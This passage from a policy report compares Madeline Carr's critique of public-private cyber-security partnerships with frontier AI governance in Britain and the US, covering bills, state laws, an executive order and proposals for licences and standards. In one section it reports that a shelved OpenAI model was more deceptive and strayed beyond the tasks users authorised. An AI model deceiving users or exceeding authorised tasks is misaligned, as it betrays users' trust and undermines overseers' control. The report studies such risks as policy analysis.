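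Parliament and the government have argued over how far the state's role should go. In June 2026 MPs voted by 255 to 77 against requiring a digital sovereignty strategy, which would have covered foreign interference and reliance on foreign technology, according to a summary in Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. Two months later, the government floated further measures for essential services, including a possible ban on buying from risky vendors, according to Woollacott's *UK gov floats new essential services measures in Cyber Security and Resilience* (2026). In October it followed with an amendment meant to help it learn how AI cyber-security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

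Peers also debated making executives personally liable, according to the SC Media UK headline *UK peers debate personal liability for executives in cybersecurity bill*. Personal liability would give executives a stronger reason to act, but punishing them would not in itself compensate a shop that lost a week's trade in a power cut.

The Commons considered the Lords' amendments on 24 November 2026, and the bill was still going through Parliament four days later, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026). The trade site ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) does not expect it to have much practical effect until about 2028, because many of the details depend on further regulations. The government still uses voluntary methods. In September its technology department, DSIT, used the *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026) to invite businesses to sign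 a Cyber Resilience Pledge. The British partnership continues, but its most important members now also have legal duties.

### The United States changes direction

American policy moved in the same direction for a time. In its March 2023 strategy, the Biden administration wrote that voluntary measures had brought improvements but that the lack of mandatory requirements had led to inadequate and inconsistent results. It also argued that the market often disadvantaged owners who invested in security, and it proposed making software companies liable for insecure products. This position is close to Carr's diagnosis and very different from the Bush administration's 2003 strategy.

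New rules were harder to introduce than the strategy suggested. The Transportation Security Administration had already imposed requirements on pipeline companies after a ransomware attack shut down Colonial Pipeline in 2021. But when the Environmental Protection Agency told states in March 2023 to check cyber security during inspections of public water systems, three states sued and water associations joined them. In October, the agency withdrew the requirement. Public bodies supply most Americans' water, so the resistance cannot have come only from shareholders protecting their profits.

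Congress had more success with reporting. Once a final rule takes effect, a 2022 law will require owners of critical infrastructure to report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours. The law bars regulatory action and lawsuits based solely on a company's report. Companies therefore have a clear responsibility to report, but the report itself exposes them to little accountability or liability. This may be sensible, because GAO had found that companies kept quiet partly because they feared disclosure. The federal cyber-security agency missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule and set a new target of May 2026.

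The older, voluntary side of the partnership also lost some of its supports. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security abolished the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which since 2006 had let officials and companies discuss security in private. McCarthy had cited the council as an example of how large firms benefit from the partnership. A 2015 law had protected companies from lawsuits when they shared information about threats. Congress let it expire on 30 September 2025 and revived it in November, but only until the end of January 2026. In its March 2026 cyber strategy, the Trump administration promised to streamline regulation and reduce the burden of compliance.

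Carr was right that the American arrangement was fragile, but these events do not support her explanation that conflicting interests and unclear responsibilities would undermine the partnership. The department closed the council during a wider cut in advisory bodies, and Congress failed to renew the information-sharing law on time. Industry groups had wanted to keep both the council and the law.

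## Does the argument apply to frontier AI?

Carr's 2016 article does not discuss AI. She later took up the subject in a six-month fellowship at the Human Technology Institute in Sydney, announced in UTS's *Professor Global Politics & Cybersecurity at University College London to join HTI* (November 2023). She planned to study why countries such as the US, China and Australia govern AI differently, and what each expects from it and fears about it. Her method, the social construction of technology, examines how the beliefs and interests of different groups shape what a technology becomes. The project included China, where the 2016 article had called for further study. But the announcement does not connect the project to her argument about partnerships, so the comparison below is this report's and may not reflect her view.

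Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and frontier developers are the companies that build them. One important similarity to Carr's power companies is that these developers are private firms making decisions whose worst consequences would fall mostly on other people.

### Does safety pay?

Carr expects owners to stop paying for protection once it costs them more than it saves. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, looks like a counterexample. According to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026), OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble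 staying within the tasks users had authorised.

OpenAI gave up a launch, but probably not much money. Its next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI #195* (2026), and few customers want software that deceives them. Giving up the launch may have served both safety and profit, as the £0.3m measure does in the invented example. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that mainly endangered other people, for instance by finding flaws in their software.

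The case better supports Carr's argument about accountability. OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and judged the results. If it had released the model anyway, outsiders might have learned about the problem only from the model's behaviour.

Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, gives a reason to expect less restraint when safety is expensive. Developers bear the cost of slowing down or keeping emergency capacity in reserve, while the benefits spread across society, so they will tend to invest too little. Competition adds to the pressure, and Mengesha notes that Anthropic's proposals allow a developer to lower its safeguards if someone else passes a capability threshold without them. A local water company rarely faces this problem, because its customers cannot switch to a rival that spends less on security. The argument is theoretical, and Mengesha does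 not measure how far spending falls short.

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) gives rough estimates of how long it would take to protect models from theft, which is one part of the problem. Using a scale of security levels from the research organisation RAND, it estimates that developers could defend themselves against moderately sophisticated attackers within about a year, and against highly sophisticated ones within two to three years, with private investment. Defence against states with billion-dollar budgets would take at least five years and need government support. A trained model can represent billions of dollars of research, so developers have good reason to pay for much of this protection themselves. They have too little reason to pay for the level that matters most for national security, much as the operator in the invented example declines the £2m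 measure. The paper discloses that some of its contributors work for firms that sell AI security services and could profit from its recommendations.

### Who can stop a release?

In the early 2000s, American officials said they lacked the expertise and authority to secure private networks, while companies refused to accept liability for national security. Today's AI companies and ministers talk about their responsibilities very differently.

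In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal law, OpenAI argues that democratic governments, rather than "private companies acting alone", must determine the rules and accountability mechanisms. It wants Congress to require government evaluations of the most capable models before public release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would carry out the evaluations once it had enough expertise and staff. OpenAI also opposes blanket protection from liability, which Carr's account of industry would not predict.

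But CAISI would only recommend changes. It could not "approve or block deployments", and developers would still decide whether to release. A developer that ignored its advice would have to publish the findings and explain its response. If CAISI missed its legal deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could go ahead without penalty. Congress could therefore weaken the check by underfunding CAISI.

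The British government makes a stronger claim to responsibility. In a speech on 12 October 2026, AI minister Kanishka Narayan said that the government's first responsibility was to keep the country safe and that it would legislate "wherever necessary" (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*). Yet in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), he appealed to developers: "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system." The developer still decides whether its control is adequate. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, the commentator Ritchie points out that Britain regulates AI where people use it but relies on voluntary principles for the models. He wants compulsory testing before release.

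Narayan compared the present with the Industrial Revolution. Parliament had passed laws to protect children in factories, he said, but they achieved little until 1833, when it created an inspectorate of four people for thousands of mills. Britain's situation with AI is roughly the reverse, because the AI Security Institute has over a hundred technical experts and is testing the latest models, but a developer can release one without the institute's approval.

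Carr's premise that government and industry each disclaim responsibility for security therefore needs changing for AI. OpenAI and the British government both accept a share of responsibility, and both leave the release decision with the developer. This leaves a gap in accountability, because neither arrangement yet gives a public body the power to stop a developer that makes a bad decision.

### Who knows what

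AI developers face the same obstacles to information sharing that arose earlier. Gekker and colleagues report that developers have limited access to classified intelligence about the states trying to steal from them. They suggest adapting the security clearances that defence contractors use, partly because ordinary background checks miss foreign recruitment. North Korean operatives have obtained American IT jobs with stolen identities and AI-generated pictures, and a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets to benefit China. Clearances would help with hiring, but they may not make the intelligence usable, since GAO found earlier that cleared staff often could not act on it without exposing it.

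Developers do share some information with each other. Chris Meserole runs the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. He told a House subcommittee that all six had joined an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities (Meserole, *The AI Security Landscape*, 2026). He asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export-control law allows, and on when the government might have to disclose what companies tell it in confidence. GAO heard similar worries about disclosure in 2010.

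Meserole would rather strengthen existing channels than build new institutions, because trust takes time to build. Gekker and colleagues favour a dedicated centre like those in finance and energy, because they see gaps in the Forum's membership and in how much security detail it handles. Either approach could work for firms that want to cooperate, but would do little about a developer that prefers to keep a dangerous discovery secret.

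That is a bigger problem for AI than it was for power companies. In Carr's account, companies complained that government was slow to share its warnings. With frontier AI, government also depends on developers to learn what the hazard is. Meserole told Congress that the latest models' hacking abilities followed a trend that had been under way for nearly two years, but that policymakers had been relatively unaware of it. He treats this as a reason to strengthen the existing voluntary channels, but it is also evidence that those channels had not worked very well.

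### An executive order and three state laws

Donald Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June 2026, which is also the date on OpenAI's blueprint. According to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026), the White House had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), directs the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies to develop classified tests of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".

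Developers may then choose to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order states that this part of it does not authorise any mandatory licence or clearance for new models. Unlike officials in the early 2000s, the Trump administration claims the expertise to test private companies' systems, but it still declines the authority to require testing. The tests cover only cyber capabilities, so a deceptive model that was poor at hacking would not qualify.

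Three states have created actual duties. OpenAI describes their laws as sharing common requirements, but they differ in detail:

- **California's SB 53** has been in force since January 2026. It requires developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and gives companies 15 days to report incidents. As enacted in 2025, it reserves its main duties for frontier developers with more than $500m in annual revenue and caps penalties at $1m per violation.
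- **New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027. It also applies to large frontier developers with revenue above $500m and requires published frameworks, but they must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Fines reach $1m for a first violation, according to The Paypers's *New York RAISE Act* (2026).
- **Illinois's SB 315** takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

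These laws make it fairly clear who is responsible for what. The developer must publish, report and, in Illinois, submit to an audit, and the state can take action against it if it doesn't. That is more accountability than most American infrastructure sectors had when Carr wrote.

The penalties are small, however. A company with $500m in annual revenue takes in about $1.4m a day, so the maximum fine for a first violation in New York is less than a day's revenue for the smallest developers covered. Developers also write the frameworks they publish, so an auditor can catch a company breaking its own rules but may be less able to object if those rules are too weak.

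The laws do less to settle who pays for the damage. Fines go to the state, so a hospital that lost its computers to an AI-assisted attack would still have to sue for compensation. The executive order does not mention compensation. OpenAI wants Congress to adopt the states' requirements nationally, add to them, and then override state laws on the same risks. A single set of rules would be simpler, but developers would answer to fewer authorities.

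### Where the comparison breaks down

A power company is mainly a target, but a frontier developer also makes something that other people can use to attack, or that may cause harm by itself. This weakens the argument Carr heard from industry that the state should deal with criminals and hostile governments. According to Meserole, attackers linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea have already used advanced AI agents, and fairly unskilled criminals have profited from AI-generated ransomware.

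Small utilities with weak defences are especially exposed, which makes Carr's original problem worse. Suppose AI-assisted attackers doubled the risks in the invented example. The £2m measure would then cut the yearly chance of an outage from 10 to 2 per cent. The measure would be worth £16m a year to society but only £0.8m to the operator, so the operator would still decline it. The developer whose model helped the attackers would bear none of the loss unless a court made it pay.

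AI can also make defence cheaper. The Cabinet Office says two pilots using frontier models helped find and fix over a thousand potential vulnerabilities in government systems. Trump's order directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to such tools. If these tools brought the price of the measure below £0.8m, the operator would buy it without a new rule. Nobody yet knows whether attackers or defenders will gain more from AI.

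Frontier developers are also few. The technology-policy analyst Dean Ball argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that this makes them easier to monitor without a large expansion of government. Inspecting half a dozen companies is more manageable than inspecting thousands of water systems. But a single reckless developer could do more harm than a careless utility, and a government that depends on a few companies for its best technology may hesitate to punish them.

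Expertise is the hardest difference to judge. Gekker and colleagues write that a small number of developers hold much of the knowledge most critical to security. A regulator may therefore need the companies' help to check them. But the companies lack some things government has, such as classified intelligence, secure sites and specialists in nuclear and biological weapons. The two sides need each other more than the partners Carr describes did, which gives a partnership a better chance of lasting but does not make it more accountable.

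A British regulator can inspect a power station in Britain, but Narayan acknowledged that a country cannot isolate itself when models are openly distributed. A national law can bind the developers within its reach and still leave the public exposed to a model from abroad.

### Licences, standards or a closer partnership

Ball proposes a system of private governance in which a government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards, and developers could choose whether to join one. Each body would audit its members every year. In return, members would be protected from lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing their models, unless the members had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. A body could withdraw a member's protection, and the commission could revoke the licence of a negligent body.

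Ball thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly, while competing bodies could try different methods. He also distrusts the courts. He argues that almost any misuse of a general intelligence is foreseeable, so developers could face claims for nearly everything people do with it, even though we do not let victims of phone fraud sue the phone company.

His plan answers part of Carr's objection to self-regulating networks, because it keeps the monitoring that Dunn-Cavelty and Suter would give up. It is weaker on compensating victims. If a criminal used a certified model to black out a city, shops and households would usually be unable to recover anything from the developer, and the criminal would rarely have enough money to compensate them. The comparison with a phone company is also imperfect, because an AI model can do the skilled part of a crime and its developer can train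 it to refuse, whereas a phone line only carries a fraudster's words. Competition between private regulators might also reward the most lenient one, although the threat of losing a licence would limit this.

Mandatory standards are the main alternative. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND report by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), examines seven American security regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The bodies that set them up had all concluded that the market alone would not produce adequate protection. The regimes worked less well when they lacked capable leadership, clear requirements, checks on compliance or means of enforcement. The researchers used these cases and interviews to develop four options for AI, which they rated as follows.

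| Approach | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standards enforced by government | High | High | High |
| Authorisation to sell to federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification led by industry | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with voluntary collaboration | Low | Low | Low |

The ratings are judgements rather than measurements, and the regimes they rate do not yet exist for AI. Mitch and colleagues do not say which regime is best. They think strict government standards may be justified if frontier AI could eventually cause a catastrophe, and lighter ones if the risks are more modest.

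Government standards come closest to what Carr's diagnosis implies, because they give the developer a definite duty and a regulator the power to suspend its operations. Their main limitation is that RAND's options concern protecting AI systems from theft, misuse and compromise. A well-protected model can still behave badly, and tighter security would not have made OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra less deceptive.

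Gekker and colleagues argue for a closer partnership. They say that only government can provide counterintelligence and secure sites, and that companies should not have to pay alone for protection that mostly benefits the nation. They suggest subsidies, shared facilities and purchasing commitments tied to verified security, with independent audits and clear rules about who decides what. Their proposal is much closer to Rosenau's advice on partnerships than the early cyber-security strategies were. It also raises Carr's question about subsidy again, since taxpayers would help protect assets whose profits stay private. A fair bargain would give the public something in return, such as inspection rights or a say over release.

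*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) goes much further, proposing a US-led partnership in which allied governments would invest with chip designers, cloud companies and developers to build frontier AI. Possible members include Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada. Ministers could then hardly claim that safety was a matter for private companies. But their money and prestige would also depend on the project's success, so they might find it harder to abandon a model that failed its tests.
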